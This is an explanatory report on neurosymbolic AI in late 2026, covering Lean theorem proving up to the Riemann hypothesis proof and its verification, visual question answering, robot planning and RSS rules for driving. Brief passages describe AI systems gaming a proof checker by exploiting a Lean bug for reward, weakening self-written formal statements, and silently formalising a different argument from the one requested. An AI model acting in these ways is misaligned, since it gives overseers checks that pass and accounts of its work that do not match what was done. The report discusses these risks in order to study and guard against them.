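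A prover needs many different theorems to practise on, whereas a chess program can generate endless games from one starting position. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language with AI is called autoformalisation. Many of the translations were presumably wrong, but that hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

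For hard problems, the system also trained during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and simplifications, and practised on them until it could solve the original. This training is the main reason the system took so long to find solutions.

### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

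| Year | Models writing in natural language | Systems writing formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No comparable result | 28 of 42, with up to three days for a problem |
| 2025 | 35 of 42, within contest time | 30 of 42 in three days, with a further solution later |
| 2026 | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. AlphaProof's three included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. The two systems solved neither combinatorics problem and together finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, so the score doesn't measure whether the systems could do that themselves.

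A year later the natural-language models were ahead. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each read the problems in English, wrote proofs in English, and solved five of the six within the nine hours that contestants get. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, took three days, eight times as long, and earned fewer points (30). Harmonic, a startup, announced Lean proofs for five of the problems about a week after the contest.

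In 2026 general models earned a perfect score in the contest, and so did AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, with proofs that Lean had checked. Contest scores no longer distinguish the two kinds of system.

These results are not all equally well verified. In 2025 the IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions and confirmed ByteDance's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions. Two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked DeepMind's 2024 solutions under the IMO's marking rules. When a company privately tests its system on written proofs, the reliability of the result depends on the markers and the conditions the company chose. The marker matters less for Lean proofs, since anyone who has the files can rerun the check, but outsiders still can't check how long the system took or whether people helped it.

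*Seed-Prover 1.5*, a December 2025 paper from ByteDance, acknowledges that formal proving is "computationally expensive" compared with proving in natural language, particularly from undergraduate level up. The system deals with this by first writing an informal proof, then breaking it into lemmas in Lean and proving those separately. It solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, within nine hours, compared with the six hours students get. It also solved 88% of a large collection of older Putnam problems, 80% of a graduate-level set and 33% of a doctoral-level set. In effect, ByteDance used the natural-language model as part of the formal prover, and much of the progress in Lean since then seems to have come the same way.

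### Specialised provers and general models

If a general model can write a good informal proof, it may also be able to write the proof in Lean, which would make specialised provers unnecessary. Results from two 2026 benchmarks seem to conflict on this. In ProofGap (September), which tests single steps of proofs, every general model beat every specialised prover, but MathAdv (August) found general models weak in Lean.

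Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models' size and in how much computation they are allowed. Specialised provers tend to be small. AlphaProof's network has about 3 billion parameters, and Goedel-Prover-V2, one of the best open provers of 2025, has at most 32 billion. The leading general models are almost certainly much larger, and a larger model can memorise more of Mathlib, which helps a great deal when the task is to find one missing step. General models also depend on long reasoning before they answer. Under a tight limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they have to write Lean with almost no reasoning first, and one wrong theorem name stops the file from compiling.

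Developers of specialised provers also usually rely on search, letting the prover make many attempts at a problem and keeping any proof that Lean accepts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of a standard set of competition problems with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192. These scores are not directly comparable with those of a general model that gets one attempt.

Feedback on each step can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a proof. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and a proof has 20 steps. Without feedback, the whole proof has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success. If Lean checks each step and the model can retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time (treating the attempts as independent), and the whole proof succeeds about 95% of the time. So a model that is excellent at single steps can still do poorly on whole proofs, and a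 weaker model with search can beat it.

So I think the two findings are compatible. ProofGap is evidence that general models are now better at Lean, step for step, and MathAdv is evidence that this skill does not always produce finished proofs. Neither result settles which side would do better if both spent the same amount of money. Lean's developers host a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, where AxiomProver is first with 264 solved, but it doesn't settle the question either, because entrants submit whatever they managed to solve.

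### Research mathematics in 2026

Competition problems are short and have known solutions, but during 2026 AI systems moved on to open problems. According to Lean's timeline, Google DeepMind announced in May that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, had solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In early September Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the formal proof in eleven days. Anthropic says it is about 13 million lines long, or about 10.5 million excluding generated boilerplate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024. Hales's formal proof, of a different theorem, took eleven years. Claude's code is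 probably far longer than people would have needed, but this is still a remarkable fall in the labour that a formal proof takes.

Then on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. It adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

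How many of these papers had Lean proofs depends on what one counts. OpenAI announced only that "many" did. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, he found that the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were complete. Either way, more than half of the papers relied on written arguments alone. OpenAI's own notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

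OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had been formalised, but three withdrawals are too few to show that Lean works. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code and withdrawals were random, there would be a 17% chance that all three came from that group. If the three papers shared the same error, the withdrawals are also closer to one event than to three.

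The better argument for formal proof is that some results depend on others. One of the release's most important papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either could invalidate its proof. The release also includes a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By contrast, the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a sceptic has very little to read.

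### The Riemann hypothesis and the checks on its proof

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. There is no paper; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

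Torres summarizes Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine as contrasting Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt each. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in a simpler setting and then moved the search to another, where he thought two ideas could be combined. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

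Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way, so establishing its correctness depended on the proof checker. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The checks follow four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for any Lean code written by AI.

An AI system that writes its own formal statement might write one that is easier to prove than the intended one. In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it long before anyone had a proof. The statement is that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the function has no proper value but Lean needs to assign one.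 Experts in number theory and in Lean have vetted it.

Next, the code has to compile, which rules out plain errors and missing files. Compiling is hard at this size. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same exported proof file.

The third check is that the code proves exactly that statement. In 17 million lines, an author could define a second function called zeta, or change something the statement depends on, and the final theorem would still look right. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem that the library proves, and both found them identical.

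The last risk is that Lean itself is wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, described a bug that let a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's theorem through every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A model that gets a reward whenever Lean accepts its code might find such a bug without anyone intending it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof with Lean's official kernel and several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, so an error would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not run.

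After this, little is left to doubt. The result still depends on the soundness of set theory, but so does ordinary mathematics, and a hardware fault would have had to affect many machines in the same way. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves a generalised version for a wider family of functions, but the statement of that version needs a separate comparison.

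### Whether the statement means what people intended

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state formally, since its statement is short and its definitions were already in a library that people trust. Buzzard's article has a two-line example of how a formal statement can be wrong. It defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The definition looks right and Lean accepts it, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

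That mistake would have surfaced quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement true but weaker than intended. Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to many thousands of pages. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a particular list. If the formal list had left out a group, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. If a definition on the list is instead too broad and includes groups that don't belong, the theorem is still true but weaker.

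Somebody has to read the definitions to rule this out. Buzzard estimates that the crucial part is about 5,600 lines of a library written by an AI, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He says the strongest evidence for now that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Just stating the Hodge conjecture formally, another famous open problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The guarantee depends more on human reading when a theorem needs more definitions that Mathlib lacks.

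Leech and colleagues made a related complaint about OpenAI's release. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, though Buzzard expected that most of them would match.

### Whether the formal proof matches the written one

Even when the statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, this does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, start with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof compiled even though the written proof was wrong.

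Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean proof as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

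The cause is a small difference in method. Both arguments add up terms over all pairs of whole numbers k, and such a sum is finite only if the terms shrink faster than 1/|k|². The paper's terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is enough. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. The Lean proof also uses a different argument to bound the pressure, and the resulting estimate is hard to compare with the paper's.

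This does not affect the truth of the main theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues say, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. It matters to someone who wants to build on the paper's m + 4 lemma, because Lean has never checked that lemma. Such a reader should either use the Lean version or referee the paper in the ordinary way.

They also prove a general result, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem at a fixed level of a standard hierarchy, and so harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. I find this less worrying than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case over all possible texts. Similarly, no program can decide whether every program stops, yet programmers establish it for particular programs every day. The mismatches may not be hard to find in practice. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra Ultra that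 they suspected a problem with the lemma, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

As Torres points out, the Riemann proof avoids the problem because it has no written version that could differ from the Lean code. This also means that nobody yet has an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

### Which part of the hybrid lasted

General models now do some of the work that specialised models did, but so far they have not replaced the proof checker. AlphaProof's network could only write Lean tactics. Two years later Claude, a general model, wrote the formal proof of Fermat's theorem and helped to find the Riemann proof. Taylor's instructions for verifying one's own papers require only a subscription to a frontier model. Specialised systems still produce results, such as Axiom's perfect Olympiad score and its classification proof, but they are no longer the only systems doing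 formal mathematics. The checker has, if anything, become more useful as models improved, because they now produce proofs faster than people can read them.

The obvious alternative to a proof checker is a general model that reads ordinary proofs and looks for mistakes. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him with problems that AI models had helped them find. That is very impressive, and it may be all the checking anyone wants for most papers. But a model's failure to find a mistake doesn't show that there is none, and I doubt many mathematicians would have accepted 250,000 pages on that basis.

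Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like Lean, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think this would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Still, mathematicians have begun to want their results checked in Lean even when no one requires it. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, mentions that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on fluid equations, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

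## Vision, robots and driving, where rules are added to learned perception

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels the way mathematicians define a prime number, so a system that works from camera images has to learn what things look like. Any hand-written rules can act only on the learned part's output.

Engineers once wrote much of the perception by hand too. Until 2012, the leading vision systems computed features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each patch of a photo, and learned only how to classify photos from those features. The ImageNet contest that year had 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories, and a deep network called AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels. Its top five guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test photos, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Most hybrids since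 then have used a network for perception and passed its output to the symbolic part.

### Questions about simple scenes

In visual question answering, a system answers written questions about a picture. CLEVR, a widely used test from 2017, pairs computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions made from 90 templates. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a hybrid in which one network turns the picture into a table of objects, another translates the question into a short program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program on the table.

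Suppose the question is "How many cubes are the same colour as the large cylinder?" and the first network produces this table:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Red | Metal | Cylinder |
| 2 | Small | Red | Rubber | Cube |
| 3 | Large | Blue | Metal | Cube |
| 4 | Small | Red | Metal | Sphere |

The second network translates the question into five operations, which the interpreter carries out in order:

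| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the large objects | 1, 3 |
| Keep the cylinders | 1 |
| Find the other objects of the same colour | 2, 4 |
| Keep the cubes | 2 |
| Count | Answer: 1 |

The interpreter makes no logical mistakes, but if the first network had recorded object 2 as purple, the answer would have been 0. A person could at least find that error by comparing the table with the picture.

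Yi and colleagues compared their system with several rivals:

| System | Example programs used in training | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.6% |
| Relation network (end-to-end) | 0 | 95.5% |
| IEP (writes a program, runs it with learned modules) | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| MAC (end-to-end) | 0 | 98.9% |
| Hybrid | 90 | 74.4% |
| Hybrid | 180 | 89.5% |
| Hybrid | 270 | 99.8% |

The best hybrid made about a fifth as many errors as MAC. It also saved data, but less than the figure of 270 programs suggests. After learning from those programs, it trained on the answers to all the training questions, about 700,000 according to *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020). It could reach the same accuracy with 9,000 questions, but only if every one came with its program. Its perception network needed 4,000 pictures, compared with 70,000 in the CLEVR training set, but it also needed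 labels for the objects in them, which MAC did not. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) later removed the need for both the programs and the object labels.

For assurance, the more interesting result is that the hybrid recovered 88% of the true programs after 500 examples, while IEP recovered only half even after 9,000. IEP often got the right answer from a long, wrong program. The hybrid's interpreter can do only what the program specifies, so a wrong program usually produces a wrong answer, which training can correct.

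CLEVR also suits this design unusually well because its operations and kinds of object are few enough for people to specify in full. Yi and colleagues wrote an interpreter function for every operation that the templates use, and each object is one of only 96 combinations of size, colour, material and shape.

### Real photographs

GQA, a 2019 test, asks similar questions about real photos. Its vocabulary has 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations, so a table of objects is much harder to fill in correctly. People answer about 89% of the questions correctly, and the best system at the test's release scored 54%. The Neural State Machine, a hybrid also from 2019, predicted a graph of objects with probabilities instead of firm labels and moved through the graph step by step. It scored about 63%, while LXMERT, an end-to-end model from the same year, scored about 60%. Hybrids lost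 their near-perfect accuracy, though, because their logic had to work from unreliable perception.

In 2023, VisProg (Allen Institute for AI) and ViperGPT (Columbia University) replaced the specially trained question translator with a general language model. The model writes a program that calls ready-made vision networks. To answer "Are there more mugs than people at the table?", the program would run a detector once for mugs and once for people, then compare the counts. Neither system needed training on GQA.

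VisProg answered 50.5% of a sample of GQA questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for one of its own vision networks answering directly. ViperGPT scored 48.1% in March 2023, ahead of the 44.7% of BLIP-2, an end-to-end model that also had no GQA training. InstructBLIP, another end-to-end model without GQA training, overtook ViperGPT in May with 49.5%. By October, LLaVA-1.5, which did train on GQA questions, had reached 63%. Leading developers now rarely publish GQA scores, so these hybrids cannot be compared well with the models of late 2026.

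General models have since adopted the method. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate an image while reasoning about it. It scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photos, compared with 73.9% for the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so cropping may explain only part of the gap. Google reported a cleaner comparison in January 2026, in which letting Gemini 3 Flash run code on images improved its results on most vision tests by 5–10%. As with ViperGPT, a symbolic interpreter runs the code and improves the results, but one model now both processes the image and decides when to write a program.

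Some researchers keep the rule outside the model so that the model cannot alter it. In *VLC*, by Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) names the concepts in a picture. A logical circuit then applies the task's rule exactly to those names. As in CLEVR, the guarantee covers only this last step.

### A robot arm and the Tower of Hanoi

Robots have to act on what they see, often for many steps in a row. The end-to-end approach uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA with a hybrid on a simulated Tower of Hanoi, in which a robot arm must move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take at least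 seven moves, and four take at least 15.

The VLA was π0, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They trained a second version to follow one instruction at a time, such as "Pick the red block", and gave it a perfect plan.

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, none of which showed a complete game. A solver derived the rules from these moves and some human labels, and wrote them in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A conventional planner found the sequence of moves, an object detector located the blocks, and small networks controlled the arm.

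| | VLA | VLA with a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |

Training the hybrid took about one-eightieth of the energy used to train the VLA. Both amounts are small, since the VLA's 68.5 megajoules is 19 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars of electricity. Neither includes the energy for π0's original training, which is shared across many users.

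In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus takes the result as evidence that VLAs, like language models, generalise badly on this puzzle. That is a fair reading of the four-block results, where both VLAs seemed to replay the three-block solution. On three blocks, the VLA's low score may simply reflect errors that accumulate over individual moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, seven independent moves all succeed 38% of the time, close to the 34% observed. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93%, and it scored 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to imprecise movements. Much of the hybrid's lead therefore came from better grasping, helped by a dedicated block detector, and less from better reasoning.

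The perfect plan did not help the second VLA at all, which supports the same conclusion. A correct plan is of little use if the arm drops the blocks. The hybrid failed in 22% of its four-block games, probably for a similar reason, since its planner easily solves puzzles of this size.

The comparison also covers only one puzzle in one simulator and one VLA, which first appeared in 2024, and the puzzle has exact rules that a planner can use. Duggan and colleagues left on a default setting in the VLA's training code that did not suit their data, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern. Marcus adds that the hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

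More training can remove much of the weakness on long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to a different VLA. Success on the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated arm tasks, rose from 17.3% to 97.6% without a symbolic planner. This is strong evidence that VLAs can carry out long tasks, though these tasks differ from the Tower of Hanoi.

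Symbolic plans still seem to help when a vision-language-action model (VLA) is mediocre. *NS-VLA* (2026) splits an instruction into a list of basic actions and gives the network one at a time, moving on only when the conditions for the next are met. On a real arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts at simple pick, move and place tasks, compared with 40 for a VLA without the list. In simulated homes, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) had a vision-language model report only the facts relevant to the task and left the rest to a symbolic search. It succeeded 94.5–99.5% of the time in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, well above the same models acting directly. Small models with the search also beat much larger ones without it. In these cases, the explicit part improved performance without reducing success, but none of the systems can guarantee that the robot will do what its plan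 specifies.

### A rule for following another car

Driving has much higher stakes, and companies have spent far more on it. Early self-driving systems divided the job into sensing, planning and acting, with many hand-written rules in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, trace the move from this design to large driving models that go directly from sensor data to driving actions. Rules can still have a role if they only check the plans the network makes.

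The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from five common-sense principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and turned them into mathematics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

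d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At this speed, that happens to match the two-second rule that many human drivers learn.

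If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must stop accelerating within its response time and brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the rear car to stop in time, even in the worst case. So there is no collision before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies from there. The car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small.

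The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and in the worst case the gap is 5 metres too short. Setting b_max to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would then have to leave 65 metres, as if every car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

RSS is intended to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because no action can protect a car boxed in on a motorway from everyone around it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes full safety proofs for automated driving as the ultimate goal of RSS, and work remains to reach it.

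Engineers can combine the rule with any driver. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller, possibly a neural network, normally drives. A switch monitors the RSS condition. When the condition fails, a simple controller takes over, carries out the proven response, and hands back control once the gap is comfortably safe. As with Rizkallah's route checker, engineers can replace the network without redoing the proof. But when a plan fails the check, a car can't just return no plan, so the fallback has to be safe as well.

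### What Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye run

In late 2026 these four companies still advertise opposing philosophies, but most of them mix learned driving with some separate safety part.

| Company | Main driver | Separate or explicit part | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three large components, trained together end to end | Layer that checks every planned path; detailed maps | Driverless taxis in several US cities |
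| Tesla | Network that imitates good human driving | Little public detail | Robotaxis in Austin and elsewhere; supervised driving in private cars |
| Wayve | One large network | A "safety expert" subsystem, with little public detail | Supervised taxis in London |
| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | RSS; crowd-sourced maps | Driver assistance; its own US robotaxis planned for 2027 |

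Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has driven the most miles without anyone at the wheel. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three components. The first quickly combines camera, lidar (laser distance measurement) and radar data into a list of objects and other learned signals. The second, a slower vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. The third uses both sets of signals to plan a path. Waymo trains all three together, but the system keeps explicit objects and road features, partly so that other software can check the plan.

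Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) sides with Sutton about driving itself, preferring a few large models to "brittle human priors", but rejects a single network from pixels to steering. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can overrule it. This design resembles the simplex architecture, except that the checker is at least partly learned, since Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo has not published a proof about this layer comparable to the one for RSS.

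Tesla went furthest toward end-to-end learning. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (Understanding AI) reports that Tesla scrapped its older modular code for an end-to-end design because, in the words of its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy, "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla's *Article 39*, a document about its supervised driving system, lists the learned approach as one of the ways the system is incompatible with a UN vehicle regulation. Tesla is also expanding. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally.

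Wayve, a London startup, has also built its reputation on end-to-end learning, but its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company can't simply add data and hope hallucinations go away, so the architecture must be safe by design while remaining end-to-end. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo makes nearly the same point about hallucinations in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Wayve began carrying passengers in London through Uber in September 2026, and IoT Insider reports that a licensed driver stays in each car to supervise. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, expects private cars with Wayve's system from 2027, with the driver responsible at first.

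Mobileye keeps the most explicit structure. Its *Compound AI* (2025) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a set of principles that the system doesn't need to learn. But its planning is no longer mainly hand-written. The driving policy it showed in 2025 learns by self-play, with simulated road users on maps of real roads, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Mobileye plans to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027, which will compete with carmakers that buy its technology (Popa, 2026).

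In investor slides, Mobileye justifies built-in structure by distinguishing bias, the error from a model being too simple for reality, from variance, the error from a model fitting its training examples too closely and failing on new ones. Structure reduces variance at the risk of more bias. Sutton could reply that more data also reduces variance, without adding bias, so structure should lose in the end. That is probably right for ordinary traffic, but dangerous situations are rare, and a fleet may need to drive billions of miles to encounter enough of them. The objection is also weaker against RSS than against hand-written planning, because RSS only excludes certain actions and doesn't have to describe good driving.

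Understanding AI suggests that the companies' designs probably differ less than either side admits. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says there that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so a system with separate modules can also be end-to-end. By that definition, Waymo's main driver is end-to-end, and its checking layer makes the whole car a hybrid.

### Crash records

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted proofs because test driving can't establish very low accident rates. They assumed that people cause one fatal accident per million hours of driving and that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles an hour, confirming that would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of this. Even comparing a fleet's death rate with that of ordinary drivers is hard. The US has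 about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and if a fleet drove 200 million miles without one, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would still extend to 1.5 per 100 million.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, matching road types and crash definitions. They found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is good evidence that the whole system is safer than an average driver in those places, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the checking layer rather than lidar, maps, careful choice of routes or better learned driving.

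Tesla has no equivalent figure. Its supervised system has a human ready to intervene, so its crash rate measures the system and the driver together. Tesla describes its comparisons as observational associations that may reflect other differences between the groups. Wayve's London service is too new and too small to have a meaningful crash rate. The available data therefore don't support ranking the four architectures by safety.

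### What the rules cost

No company has published a test of the same car with and without its rule layer, so outsiders can't directly measure how much the rules hold the car back. Waymo checks every planned path and still drives far more miles than Tesla's robotaxis, which is indirect evidence that any limitation is tolerable. Lidar and detailed maps are a more visible expense, but they are there more for accuracy and backup than for the rules.

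Under RSS, the number of cars a lane can carry depends on the chosen values. With the 40-metre gap worked out above and cars 5 metres long, one lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at 72 km/h. Raising the car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared shrinks the gap to 22 metres and increases the flow to about 2,670 cars an hour. The larger gap also invites other drivers to cut in, which forces the car to brake again. Cautious assumptions could therefore make a robotaxi slow and annoying, but the guarantee covers fewer real emergencies if the assumptions are optimistic.

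### Perception remains outside the guarantee

None of these four systems has a published guarantee that covers perception. The RSS formula takes distances and speeds as inputs. If the true gap is 35 metres and the sensors measure 45, the formula classifies the car in the example above as safe when it is not. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the system won't apply its rules about cyclists.

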